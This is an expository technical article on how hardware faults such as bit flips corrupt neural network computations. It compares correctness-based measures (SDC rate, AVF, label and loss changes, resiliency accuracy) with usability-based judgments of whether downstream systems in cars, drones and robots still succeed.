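# Judging hardware faults in neural networks by output correctness or by whether the downstream task still succeeds

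## How a hardware fault reaches a network's output and the system that uses it

Neural networks run on ordinary chips, which sometimes compute the wrong number. A network uses millions or billions of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a list of objects. Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of operations in parallel. A particle from space, a worn transistor or a dip in voltage can corrupt any of these operations.

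Engineers who put neural networks into cars and drones measure how often hardware faults do harm, and they define harm in one of two ways. They can compare the network's output with the correct one and count a failure when the two differ. Or they can look at whatever uses the output (a route planner, a robot arm, a person) and count a failure only when that user can no longer do its task. The choice matters because many steps separate a wrong number deep inside a network from an action such as turning a steering wheel, and most wrong numbers never affect that action.

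### Faults, errors and failures

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. In a network that detects pedestrians, a flipped bit in the chip is the fault, the wrong number it leaves in the computation is the error, and a pedestrian missed as a result is the failure.

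These definitions nest, so a component's failure is a fault in the larger system around it. The missed pedestrian is a failure of the network but only a fault in the car, which may still brake in time because a second sensor detected the pedestrian. Much of the disagreement over how to score hardware faults arises because engineers have different levels of the system in mind.

Hardware faults are either transient or permanent. A transient fault that corrupts data without damaging the hardware is a soft error, and one that affects a single bit is a single event upset. According to *V-ABFT* (2026), a stored bit usually flips because a cosmic ray or an alpha particle strikes the circuit and releases more electric charge than a critical threshold. That threshold has dropped as manufacturers have shrunk transistors from 28 to 5 nanometres, so weaker particles can now flip a bit. The error disappears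 as soon as the program overwrites the affected data.

A permanent fault stays in the hardware. Engineers usually model it as a "stuck-at" fault, in which a wire or bit always reads 0 (or always 1) regardless of the value the circuit sends it. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, list wear, ageing and harsh surroundings among the causes. They also note that a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in memory as read-only data. A flipped bit in a weight therefore stays wrong for every later input, and they treat it as a permanent fault even when a passing particle caused it.

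### From a register to the steering wheel

A car's camera may feed images to an object detector running on a GPU. If a particle flips one bit in a GPU register, a small store for numbers the GPU is currently using, the corrupted value goes into the output of the current layer. This output is a tensor, a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers called feature maps.

Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors*, measured this first step on the operations in YOLO V3, a widely used object detector. They injected 360,000 single-bit flips, of which 137,004 (about 38%) corrupted the layer's output tensor. For most operations, the corrupted tensor usually had only one wrong value. For convolutions and batch normalisation, 22% to 57% of the corrupted tensors had several, because the GPU's parallel threads share memory in these operations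 and an error in one thread spreads to its neighbours. The wrong values tended to lie along a row of one feature map or at the same position in many maps.

The next layer takes the damaged tensor as its input and passes its own output to the layer after it, and this continues to the end of the network. The final output may be identical to the correct one, or it may have a bounding box slightly off its object, or an object may be missing or mislabelled. Li, Hari and colleagues, in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, describe a bad case in which the network labels a truck as a bird.

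The detector's output then enters the rest of the driving software. In the system that *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) describes, perception detects and tracks the objects around the car while localisation works out where the car is on the map. Planning uses both to choose a path and generate commands, which control smooths and sends to the unit that operates the accelerator, brake and steering wheel. Drones follow much the same sequence. *MAVFI* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in simulated flights, the later stages made up for most faults in perception, whereas faults in planning and control more often led to a detour or a crash.

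### How a run can end

A hardware fault during a program's run can have one of four outcomes. The fault may have no effect, and engineers then call it masked or benign. The program may crash, or the hardware may detect an error it cannot repair and stop the run. The program may hang. Or it may finish without raising an alarm but produce an output that differs from the fault-free one, which is called silent data corruption (SDC).

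*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers sort runs by the effect of a fault. They first ran each test program on a simulated GPU without a fault to get a reference, often called the golden run. They then ran it with a fault and counted the run as a hang if it took more than twice the reference time, or as a detected error if the hardware raised an exception. Otherwise, they compared memory contents with the reference and classed the fault as benign if everything matched and as a silent data corruption (SDC) if anything differed.

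How often each outcome occurs depends on the program and on where the bit flips. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in GPU registers while six small language models generated text. Averaged over the models, 21.7% of runs crashed or produced different text with one flip per run, and 85.6% did with eight. Crashes accounted for most of the increase, possibly because they stopped runs that would otherwise have produced different text.

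Crashes and hangs can be detected, and Wan and colleagues regard them as solved by restarting the process, though a car moving at 5.6 metres per second keeps travelling during the restart. An SDC goes undetected, so it triggers no restart. If it corrupts the control command, a car that should slow down may accelerate instead. For this reason, most research on faults in neural networks concentrates on SDCs.

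### Why one bit matters more than another

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form an integer *e*, and 23 mantissa bits that form an integer *m*. Its value is

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + m/2²³).

For the number 0.2 the exponent field *e* is 124 and the bracket comes to about 1.6, which gives 2⁻³ × 1.6 = 0.2. Flipping a single bit of it has very different results depending on the position:

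| Bit flipped | Role | Value after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.19999999 |
| 22 | highest mantissa bit | 0.1375 |
| 23 | lowest exponent bit | 0.4 |
| 30 | highest exponent bit | about 6.8 × 10³⁷ |
| 31 | sign bit | −0.2 |

Chai and colleagues traced one wrong text to a flip of bit 30 in a register that should have held about 0.2.

A flip in the mantissa changes a number by less than its own size. A flip in the exponent multiplies or divides it by a power of two, which is 2¹²⁸ for the highest exponent bit. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes the number larger in magnitude, and flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, and the numbers inside a network are mostly close to zero, so flipping that bit usually makes them enormous. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that flips from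 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits caused more SDCs than flips from 1 to 0.

Other experiments had similar results. Chai and colleagues found that flipping bit 30 changed the text in up to about 24% of runs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits they tested. Ruospo and colleagues corrupted the weights of two image networks, and every fault that seriously changed a prediction was in an exponent bit. But low-order flips still crashed about 17% of the language model runs. Registers also hold memory addresses, and changing an address by one can make it point to the wrong place.

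The number format also affects how often faults corrupt the output. Fixed-point formats have no exponent, but those that reserve many bits for large values carry a similar risk. Li and colleagues measured a silent data corruption (SDC) rate 260 times higher for a 32-bit fixed-point format with 10 fractional bits than for one with 26.

### How errors die out inside the network

Suppose the corrupted value of 6.8 × 10³⁷ goes into the next layer, which multiplies it by a weight of −0.5 and adds the product to a few hundred ordinary terms. The sum is a huge negative number. Many networks then apply a rectifier, a function that replaces every negative number with zero, so the sum becomes 0. The fault's only remaining effect is that one feature is zero when it perhaps should not be. If the weight had been +0.5, the whole error would have passed through the rectifier.

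Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a feature map, so it discards a value that a fault has made too small but passes on one that a fault has made too large. Normalisation layers rescale their inputs to a standard range and can shrink an outlier back towards its neighbours. Normalisation was the most tolerant component that Chai and colleagues examined in the language models, and generally fewer than 2% of the deviations they saw in its output changed the text.

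Redundancy in the data also limits the effect of faults. Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, and many features respond to the same object, so losing one pixel or feature rarely changes the result. In the drone experiments of *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021), flipped bits in the input image did little damage because of this redundancy and because each flip corrupted only one frame. The last layer was the most vulnerable, since it sets the drone's action directly and no later layer can reduce the error.

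A classifier reports the class with the largest score. If "truck" scores 0.90 and "bird" 0.04, a fault that lowers "truck" to 0.70 leaves the answer unchanged. Avižienis and colleagues call such unplanned protection "unintentional redundancy."

Li and colleagues gathered estimates from several studies of the chance that one transient error changes the output of an image network. The estimates range from roughly 0.1% to 1.6%. The studies used different fault models and number formats, so the estimates give only an order of magnitude and should not be used to rank the networks. They are much lower than the 21.7% for language models, partly because that figure includes crashes and counts any change in the text. A low average does not make a network safe. Ruospo and colleagues reject the idea that networks are inherently robust, and warn that even a weight update could change the result of a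 reliability assessment.

### Studying faults and guarding against them

Researchers study how faults spread in three main ways. In a radiation test, they put the chip in a particle beam while it runs the network. The faults are real, but the equipment is expensive, and the experimenters can't choose where a particle hits or observe much besides the final output. In fault injection, they deliberately flip bits in a simulated circuit or in the registers of a real chip as the program runs. This gives them control, but the campaigns take a long time. In error simulation, they overwrite values in the network's tensors in software, without modeling the hardware.

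Error simulation is fast, but its accuracy depends on its error model. In *Resilience of deep learning applications*, Bolchini, Cassano and Miele (2024) define an error model as a description of a fault's effect at the level where the researcher works, whereas a fault model describes what goes wrong in the hardware. In the YOLO study, running the whole detector once under the fault injector took about 15 minutes, so 360,000 runs would have taken about ten years. Using error patterns from injections into single operations, Bolchini and colleagues simulated the 137,004 relevant errors in about 15 hours. Simulation and injection led to the same judgment of the detector's final output in 98.7% of cases.

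The most common fault model, a single flipped bit, is a simplification. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) cites beam experiments in which radiation corrupted rectangular blocks of an output tensor. For permanent faults, Tung and colleagues found that about half of the corrupted values had become zero, and fewer than 40% of the rest differed from the correct value by just one bit. Flipping one bit in a stored value can therefore misrepresent how large the errors from real faults are and how far they spread.

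The standard protections rely on redundancy. Memory usually has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware repair a flipped bit, so many injection studies leave memory out and target registers and arithmetic. For the computation itself, duplication with comparison (DWC) runs everything twice and signals an error if the results differ. Triple redundancy runs three copies and takes the majority result, which also corrects an error in any one copy. Running the copies one after another on the same hardware saves silicon, but a stuck wire can then produce the same wrong answer each time.

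DWC takes about twice the computation, and triple redundancy about three times. Wan and colleagues note that Tesla's self-driving chip duplicates its entire processing logic and that Nvidia's Orin chips allow full duplication. The battery-powered car they analyse drives for 7.7 hours on a charge with one 0.175-kilowatt driving computer, but adding a second identical computer would reduce that to about 6.3 hours. Hsiao and colleagues consider such redundancy infeasible for small drones because of its weight and power draw.

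Much of that overhead may go to detecting faults that would have done no harm. A comparison after each layer raises an alarm at any mismatch, including one that the next rectifier would have set to zero. A comparison at the network's output avoids those alarms but still flags a bounding box that has moved by one pixel, which the planner may tolerate. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is for rather than by its written specification, and concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable". For a neural network inside a larger machine, the dispute is over which changed outputs should count as failures.

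## Measures that compare the faulty output with the fault-free one

Correctness-based measures count a changed output as a failure if it differs from the fault-free output by more than an allowed amount. The strictest measures allow no difference, while the loosest compare only average accuracy over a test set.

Two hypothetical faults show how much judgments of a fault can differ. Given a picture of a truck, a fault-free classifier assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "truck", 0.20 to "van" and 0.10 to "bird". Fault A changes these to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Fault B changes them to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, so the classifier's output becomes "van".

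### Exact match and the SDC rate

Exact match is the strictest measure: every bit of the faulty output must equal the corresponding bit of the fault-free one. Faults A and B both fail it, as would a fault that lowered "truck" from 0.70 to 0.6999999. The SDC rate records how often this happens:

SDC rate = (runs that finish without an alarm but with a different output) ÷ (runs with a fault).

Researchers calculate the rate with different denominators. Chai and colleagues divide by every run in which they flipped a bit. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, divide only by the faults that reached a part of the machine's state visible to the program. A flip that never reaches that state lowers the first rate but doesn't change the second, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

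Exact match also requires a network that gives the same output each time it receives the same input. Language models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so two fault-free runs can differ. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, therefore made their models always choose the highest-scoring token. Chai and colleagues count a run as an SDC if even one token differs from the fault-free text, whether or not the meaning changes.

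Most mismatches do not affect a classifier's answer. Li and colleagues injected faults into AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and compared the last layer's values bit by bit with those of the fault-free run. Faults in the first layer caused a mismatch at the last layer in 19.38% of cases, and faults in the fifth layer did so in 1.63%. On average, only 5.5% of the faults that reached the last layer changed the final ranking of the labels. On these figures, duplication with comparison, which checks for an exact match while the system runs, would raise about 18 alarms for every changed ranking if applied at the last layer.

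### The architectural vulnerability factor

An SDC rate describes a set of injected faults. Processor designers wanted a number that describes a piece of hardware, and since the early 2000s they have used the architectural vulnerability factor (AVF), the probability that a fault in a given structure causes a visible error in the program's output. For a structure with *B* bits, observed over *T* clock cycles,

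AVF = (1 / *BT*) × Σ *a*(*b*, *t*),

where the sum runs over all bits and cycles, and *a*(*b*, *t*) is 1 if flipping bit *b* in cycle *t* changes the output and 0 if it does not. A branch predictor, which guesses what the program will do next so that the processor can start early, has an AVF of 0% because a wrong guess only costs time. The program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, has an AVF close to 100%. Most structures fall in between because they hold needed data only part of the time.

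Multiplying the AVF by the rate at which particles flip bits gives a failure rate. Li and colleagues make the same calculation with SDC probabilities:

FIT = Σ *R* × *S* × *P*,

where the sum runs over the chip's components, *R* is the raw fault rate per megabit, *S* is the component's size and *P* is its SDC probability. One FIT (failure in time) is one failure per billion hours. They estimated *R* at 20.49 FIT per megabit for a 16-nanometre chip. A one-megabit buffer in which 1% of faults change the label therefore contributes about 0.2 FIT. If 18 times as many faults leave some mismatch, as in the AlexNet experiment, exact match gives the same buffer 3.7 FIT. Li and colleagues cite a limit of 10 FIT for a car's whole chip under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, so the definition of a failure can decide whether a design passes.

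The AVF formula requires a yes or no on whether each flipped bit changes the output, but it does not define what counts as a change. For a neural network, the answer depends on that definition. Fault A, for example, counts as 1 under exact match and as 0 if only the label matters.

### Changes of label and confidence

Li and colleagues argued in 2017 that bit-by-bit comparison misleads for classifiers, because a classifier produces a ranked list with scores rather than a single correct value. They proposed four kinds of SDC:

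- SDC-1: the top label differs from the top label of the fault-free run.
- SDC-5: the top label is not among the top five labels of the fault-free run.
- SDC-10%: the score of the top label differs by more than 10% from its fault-free value.
- SDC-20%: the same, with a threshold of 20%.

Under fault A, "truck" is still the top label, so the fault is not an SDC-1. But the score of "truck" falls from 0.70 to 0.55, a drop of 21%, which makes the fault both an SDC-10% and an SDC-20%. The definition could also mean percentage points, in which case the drop is 15 points and fault A is only an SDC-10%. Fault B is an SDC-1, and it is also an SDC-10% and an SDC-20% under either interpretation. Neither fault can be an SDC-5, because with only three labels, every label is in the top five.

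Every SDC-5 is also an SDC-1, and every SDC-20% is also an SDC-10%, but the four classes do not form a single scale. If the top two labels score 0.41 and 0.39 and a fault swaps their scores, the top label changes, so the fault causes an SDC-1. Each score moves by only about 5%, which is too little for an SDC-10%.

The choice of class matters more when a network has fewer labels. Li and colleagues found little difference between the classes in the three networks with 1,000 labels. In the fourth, which had ten, SDC-5 was much rarer than SDC-1, and the confidence classes were more common than in the other networks. A rough calculation shows why SDC-5 was rarer with ten labels. If a fault picked the new top label at random from the others, the chance that this label was already in the top five would be 4/9 (44%) with ten labels, but only 4/999 (0.4%) with 1,000. One of the 1,000-label networks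 produced a ranking without confidence scores, so the confidence classes did not apply to it.

Li and colleagues used SDC-1 for the rest of their 2017 study. In their 2025 retrospective, they recall that before that study, engineers believed neural networks were largely resilient to soft errors because the networks tolerate small disturbances. Its experiments and follow-up studies on newer networks showed that a single fault could change a label.

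### Change in loss

Label changes are rare, and each injection shows only whether one occurred, so measuring how often they happen takes many injections. This makes it hard to find which parts of a network most need protection. ResNet50, a common image classifier, has 26,560 feature maps, and each needs its own estimate.

Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, replaced the yes or no with a continuous quantity, the cross-entropy loss. Training uses this loss to penalise a classifier for giving the true label a low probability. For one image it is

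*L* = −ln(probability of the true label).

Their measure averages the size of the change over *N* injections:

Δloss = (1/*N*) × Σ |*L*(fault-free) − *L*(faulty)|.

In the example, the fault-free loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36. Fault A raises it by 0.24 to 0.60, and fault B raises it by 0.56 to 0.92. Fault A, which SDC-1 does not count, therefore contributes a little under half as much as fault B.

The loss measure's extra information saves a lot of computing because fewer fault injections are needed. In *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*, a later version of the work, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues ranked feature maps by counting label changes over 12,288 injections per map, and used that ranking as a reference. In six of their seven networks, counting label changes came within 1% of the reference after 640 to 5,632 injections per map, while the loss measure took 128 to 1,536. The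 loss measure needed 3.2 times fewer injections on average and 9.4 times fewer in ResNet50. In the seventh network, VGG19, both methods came only within 2.5%.

The loss measure cannot give a failure rate, because an average change of 0.24 could come from many harmless shifts or from a few wrong answers. Mahmoud and colleagues use it only to rank parts of a network. The measure also takes the absolute value of the change, so it does not distinguish faults that raise the loss from faults that lower it. A fault that raised the probability of "truck" from 0.70 to 0.85 would reduce the loss by 0.19, and the formula would record this as 0.19 of vulnerability.

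In the same experiments, label changes depended strongly on the input. Mahmoud and colleagues ran 1,000 images through AlexNet and compared the number of SDCs for each image with the gap between its two highest fault-free scores (0.50 in the truck example). The rank correlation was −0.93, so images with a small gap were much more likely to change label. An SDC-1 rate therefore depends on the test images as well as the hardware, and a chip will look more reliable when tested on images with large gaps.

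### Accuracy given that a fault has occurred

Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, asked how accurate a network is on average once a fault has struck. They call this Resiliency Accuracy (RA) and define it as an expected value:

RA = Σ *p*(*j*) × *A*(*j*),

where *p*(*j*) is the probability that the fault hits location *j* and *A*(*j*) is the network's accuracy over a test set with a fault there. It is the loosest of these measures, because individual answers can change freely as long as the average holds up. Tyagi and colleagues describe RA as the AVF of a neural network, with each location scoring anywhere from 0 to 1 instead of exactly 0 or 1. The scale runs the other way, though: a high AVF is bad and a high RA is good.

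RA depends heavily on the weights *p*(*j*). Suppose that A and B are the only possible faults and the truck is the only test picture. Accuracy is 1 under fault A and 0 under fault B. If both faults are equally likely, RA is 0.5, but if A is nine times as likely as B, RA is 0.9.

Common software tools inject faults uniformly over a network's weights and intermediate values, which gives them all the same *p*(*j*). In real hardware, *p*(*j*) varies because a value that stays in the chip longer has more time to be hit. Tyagi and colleagues estimate *p*(*j*) by multiplying three shares: the layer's share of the running time, the share of the chip's storage cells that hold this type of value, and the value's share among all values of that type in the layer. In the object detector YOLOv3, a weight in the first convolutional layer was about 60 times as likely to be hit as one in the twelfth.

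They also correct for idle hardware, where a fault does no harm. A small network called CifarNet used only 26% of the simulated chip. Assuming full use gave an RA of 0.890. Allowing for the idle cells gave 0.924, which is closer to the 0.931 obtained by injecting faults into a detailed simulation of the circuit.

By this method, a fault reduced AlexNet's accuracy by 11.4% on average, whereas the uniform software method estimated a 0.7% loss. Most of the gap comes from crashes. Some storage cells control the chip's sequencing and addressing, and a fault there usually stops the run, which counts as zero accuracy in RA. When Tyagi and colleagues treated these cells as fault-free, RA was slightly above the software estimate, so silent errors alone reduced AlexNet's accuracy by less than 0.7%. A low RA may therefore mainly reflect crashes, which a system can detect and restart from, and readers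 can infer little from it about silent errors unless researchers report the two separately.

Tyagi and colleagues also compared RA with FIT rates for ten networks, counting a fault as a failure if it reduced accuracy by more than a threshold. The correlation was −0.90 with a 20% threshold and −0.53 with a 40% threshold, and changing the threshold changed which networks looked most reliable.

If "truck" is the right answer, the measures judge the two faults as follows:

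| Measure | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | failure | failure |
| AVF term, judged by exact match | 1 | 1 |
| AVF term, judged by top label | 0 | 1 |
| SDC-10% | failure | failure |
| SDC-20% | failure | failure |
| SDC-1 | no failure | failure |
| SDC-5 | no failure | no failure |
| Change in loss | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy on this picture | 1 | 0 |

### Fault-free run or ground truth

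In the table, exact match and the SDC classes compare the faulty output with the fault-free output. Accuracy compares it with the ground truth, and the loss measure uses both.

The references agree as long as the fault-free answer is right. Suppose instead that the picture shows a van. The fault-free network still answers "truck", which is now wrong, and fault B corrects it. SDC-1 records a failure, while accuracy on this picture rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls by 0.56 under fault A and by 0.81 under fault B, but Δloss counts both as damage because it takes the absolute value of the change.

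Over a whole test set, let *x* be the share of inputs on which faults turn a right answer into a wrong one, *y* the share on which they turn a wrong answer into a right one, and *z* the share on which they replace one wrong answer with another. Then

disagreement with the fault-free run = *x* + *y* + *z*,

loss of accuracy = *x* − *y*.

The loss of accuracy can never exceed the disagreement between the faulty and fault-free outputs, and is often much smaller. If, out of 1,000 answers, faults make 20 right ones wrong, make 15 wrong ones right, and replace 25 wrong ones with different wrong answers, they change 6% of the answers but reduce accuracy by only half a percentage point.

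Sraw and Deepak (2021), in *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems*, injected persistent faults into a reconfigurable chip running four networks and measured both disagreement with the fault-free output and task accuracy. With 16 faults per run, about 70% of the results of a YOLO object detector differed from the fault-free ones, while its mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, fell by 8.95%. An image classifier differed in about 35% of runs. Sraw and Deepak suggest that the detector deviated more often because its output contains more information. Differences in disagreement rates between kinds of network therefore partly reflect the size of their outputs.

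Ground-truth accuracy can hide the effect of faults when the network performs poorly without them. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per run in three language models and measured accuracy on 13 tasks. On a set of science questions, average accuracy fell from 76.31% to 73.41% when the fault occurred during the computation of the first output token. On XCOPA, a reasoning test that includes languages such as Haitian Creole, the models were close to guessing even without faults, and average accuracy fell from 55.72% to 54.37% at worst. When a fault changes a guess, the new guess is about as likely to be right as the original, so *x* and *y* nearly cancel however many answers change. Huang and colleagues conclude that such results mean little unless the fault-free model does well.

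In a few of their tests, accuracy rose slightly under faults. One model went from 82.82% to 82.87% on questions about everyday physics. They attribute fluctuations of this size to noise in the software that extracts the answer from the text, but accuracy figures alone are not enough to rule out that a few faults happened to correct mistakes.

Some researchers, including Mahmoud and colleagues in *HarDNN*, remove the conflict by discarding every input that the fault-free network gets wrong. They explain that they are not trying to improve the network's accuracy or to study how one mistake turns into another. They define a label change first against the fault-free run and then against the dataset label, and the exclusion makes the two definitions equivalent. It also removes between about 7% and 56% of the test images, depending on the network and the dataset. Classifiers tend to be less sure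 of the images they get wrong, and small gaps between scores make label changes more likely, so the exclusion probably lowers the measured SDC rate. A deployed system cannot make this selection, since nobody knows in advance which answers will be wrong.

Whether a study compares the faulty output with the true labels or with the fault-free output often depends on the available data. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020) uses the true labels for one set of experiments on traffic signs. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it compares the faulty output with the fault-free output because the labels of the test images are not public.

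The fault-free run is the better reference for judging hardware, because a fault that corrects a wrong answer does so by luck and will make other answers wrong. Ground truth is more useful for determining how much a known fault rate reduces performance, provided the network is accurate enough for a drop to be visible.

### What these measures offer and what they omit

None of these measures requires a model of how the output will be used. An engineer can test a classifier without knowing whether it will sort photographs or steer a car, and two laboratories that use the same network, inputs and faults should get the same results.

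The comparison also takes almost no computation beyond running the network, which makes very large experiments possible. Mahmoud and colleagues performed 855 million injections to compare their two ways of ranking feature maps. If each injection had required a one-minute driving simulation, running them one after another would have taken more than 1,600 years.

Unlike the looser measures, the exact-match failure rate sets an upper limit on how often silent errors can cause harm in any application. If the faulty output is identical to the fault-free one and arrives on time, nothing downstream can behave differently. The limit may be far too high, as the 18 alarms per changed ranking suggest.

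The definitions transfer well between similar networks. SDC-1 means the same thing for any classifier, so Li and colleagues could collect the results of several studies in one table in 2025. SDC-1 transfers less well to other tasks. The same table includes two driving networks that have no top label because they output a steering angle. Detectors and text generators also need their own criteria because, as Mahmoud and colleagues note, label changes do not extend naturally beyond classification.

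Most of these measures don't account for how serious an error is. SDC-1 gives the same score to a truck labelled "van" and a truck labelled "bird". The loss measure has the same limitation because it depends only on the probability of the true label, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong labels. These measures also score each output separately, so an error that lasts for one video frame counts as much as each frame of an error that lasts a minute.

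The looser measures also depend on how the output is used. Li and colleagues call SDC-1 the most critical of their four classes because later processing typically uses the top label. If the downstream system works differently, SDC-1 can miss a harmful fault or count a harmless one. For example, software that brakes for a truck only when its score is above 0.60 would brake in the fault-free run but not under fault A, which SDC-1 does not count as a failure. SDC-1 does count fault B as a failure, although software that brakes for any large vehicle would still respond correctly.

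## What makes a corrupted output usable, and the argument for counting only unusable ones

A corrupted output is usable if whatever receives it can still do its job. The same output can therefore be usable to one receiver and unusable to another. Software that brakes for any large vehicle can tolerate fault B, but software that charges tolls by vehicle type would bill the truck as a van.

### Usability as a relation

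Bolchini and colleagues consider a corrupted output usable if the downstream system can still carry out its task correctly with it. Their example is a robot that uses an object detector to grab objects. If a fault shifts the bounding box slightly, the output is usable because the robot may still be able to grab the object, but a missing box makes the output unusable because the robot does not grab the object.

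The answer depends on the output *ŷ*, the user *u*, the task *t* and the situation *s*. Usability is therefore a predicate with four arguments:

U(*ŷ*, *u*, *t*, *s*) = 1 if user *u* can carry out task *t* with output *ŷ* in situation *s*, and 0 otherwise.

Whether a corrupted output is usable can depend on the size of the error, the robot's gripper, the task and the object's surroundings. A robot might still grasp an object if the bounding box is one centimetre off, but not if it is five centimetres off. A robot with a wider gripper could tolerate a larger error. Dropping the object into a bin needs less precision than fitting it into a slot, and an object standing alone is easier to grab than one next to a wine glass.

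The predicate U(*ŷ*, *u*, *t*, *s*) does not take the fault-free output *y* as an argument, so an output can differ from *y* and still be usable, or match *y* and be unusable. To tell whether a fault caused a failure, an engineer has to evaluate the predicate on both outputs. The fault is the cause if U(*y*, *u*, *t*, *s*) = 1 and U(*ŷ*, *u*, *t*, *s*) = 0.

### From error-tolerant chips to usable images

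The idea of accepting incorrect but usable outputs began with defective chips, before it was applied to neural networks. Manufacturers normally reject any chip whose defects cause errors. In *Error-tolerance*, Breuer (2004) expected defects to become so common that designers would need other ways to get enough usable chips out of a production run, such as keeping some of the defective ones. Breuer called a circuit error-tolerant "with respect to an application" if its defects may cause errors at its outputs but the system around it still produces acceptable results. In the abstract, Breuer calls this approach "somewhat controversial".

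In *Error tolerance*, a later overview, Breuer, Chugg and colleagues simulated stuck bits in the memory that holds a digital answering machine's recorded speech and estimated how listeners would rate the sound. The estimated rating was 3.6 with no defects and fell to 3.0, the minimum they had set, when about 0.2% of the memory was defective. A conventional test would have rejected the memory for a single stuck bit. They contrast such devices with bookkeeping and flight control, where computation has traditionally had to be exact.

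*Exploiting Application-Level Correctness for Low-Cost Fault Tolerance* (Li and Yeung, 2008), which extends their 2007 paper *Application-Level Correctness and its Impact on Fault Tolerance*, applied the same reasoning to soft errors. Li and Yeung call a run correct at the application level if its result is acceptable to the user. They injected 156,205 single-bit faults into a simulated processor running nine programs. Of the faults that made a run numerically incorrect, 45.8% still led to an acceptable result in the six multimedia and artificial intelligence programs, compared with 17.6% in the three conventional programs. Two of the conventional programs compress files, and their output can vary and still be acceptable because different compressed files can restore the same original. Li and Yeung counted a compressed file as incorrect if it did not restore the original exactly.

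The words "usable" and "unusable" come from a group at the Politecnico di Milano. *A Smart Fault Detection Scheme for Reliable Image Processing Applications* (Biasielli, Bolchini and colleagues, 2019) modified duplication with comparison for a program that finds buildings in satellite photos. When the two copies of a step disagreed, the modified scheme repeated the step only if a small neural network predicted that the final image would be unusable, whereas the original scheme always repeated it. *Usability-based Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation of Image Processing Applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, 2021) used the concept to assess a motion detector before deployment. *Selective Hardening of CNNs based on Layer Vulnerability Estimation* (Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, 2022) applied the "usable/unusable paradigm" to the layers of neural networks.

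The user in these papers is often a program, so experimenters can automate the judgment by writing a usability oracle, a rule or program that labels each corrupted output as usable or unusable. The oracle in the 2019 paper compares the corrupted building map with the fault-free one and rejects it if too many areas differ by too much. It has no information about where the buildings really are, so if the fault-free map misses a building, the oracle won't reject a corrupted map for missing it too. Such an oracle tests whether the output is about as good as the fault-free one, which is the same as testing usability only when the fault-free output is usable.

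### Four combinations of output and outcome

A fault may or may not change the output, and the task may succeed or fail. For the robot, this gives four cases:

| | Task succeeds | Task fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Output unchanged** | A rectifier sets the corrupted value to zero, and the robot grabs the object. | The detector misses the object even without a fault, and the robot leaves it behind. |
| **Output changed** | The box moves slightly, and the robot still grabs the object. | The box disappears, and the robot leaves the object behind. |

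A comparison with the fault-free run counts both changed outputs as failures, even though the shift of the box is harmless. It gives a perfect score when the detector misses the object even without a fault, because the faulty and fault-free outputs are identical. Duplicating the computation would not reveal this error either, since both copies would miss the object.

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) reports a case in which changed outputs failed the task. A chip classified images while a proton beam struck it. In one series, the first 61 answers were right and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the test images showed a bird. The chip still delivered an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds and every sign of its availability stayed normal, so a monitor that checked only whether the chip was running would have missed all 39 errors.

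A harmless change can be just as visible as a harmful one. In *A Neural Network Based Fault Management Scheme for Reliable Image Processing*, Biasielli, Bolchini and colleagues show a building map that a fault has clearly damaged. The program still draws almost the same boxes around the buildings, so they class the map as usable.

### Cases that strain the definition

Two users may need different things from the same output. A corrupted building map with slightly displaced edges is good enough for counting houses, but perhaps not for measuring roofs for solar panels. If both users receive the same map, it counts as usable only if each can use it. Adding a user can therefore lower the share of usable outputs but never raise it, so an engineer who connects a new program to an existing detector has to measure usability again. Li and Yeung call the lowest acceptable quality "extremely user-dependent"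 and add that even the same person may accept different levels in different circumstances.

A fault can also delay a correct output until it is too late to use. Li and Yeung list this as a limitation of their definition, which covers only the visible result. The predicate can account for delay if *ŷ* includes the output's arrival time as well as its value. A correct braking command that arrives after the collision is then unusable. A damaged output can also be more useful than a repaired one. Repeating the slowest step of the building program takes 40 milliseconds, so if the deadline is 30 milliseconds away, a slightly wrong map now is more useful than a perfect one that arrives late.

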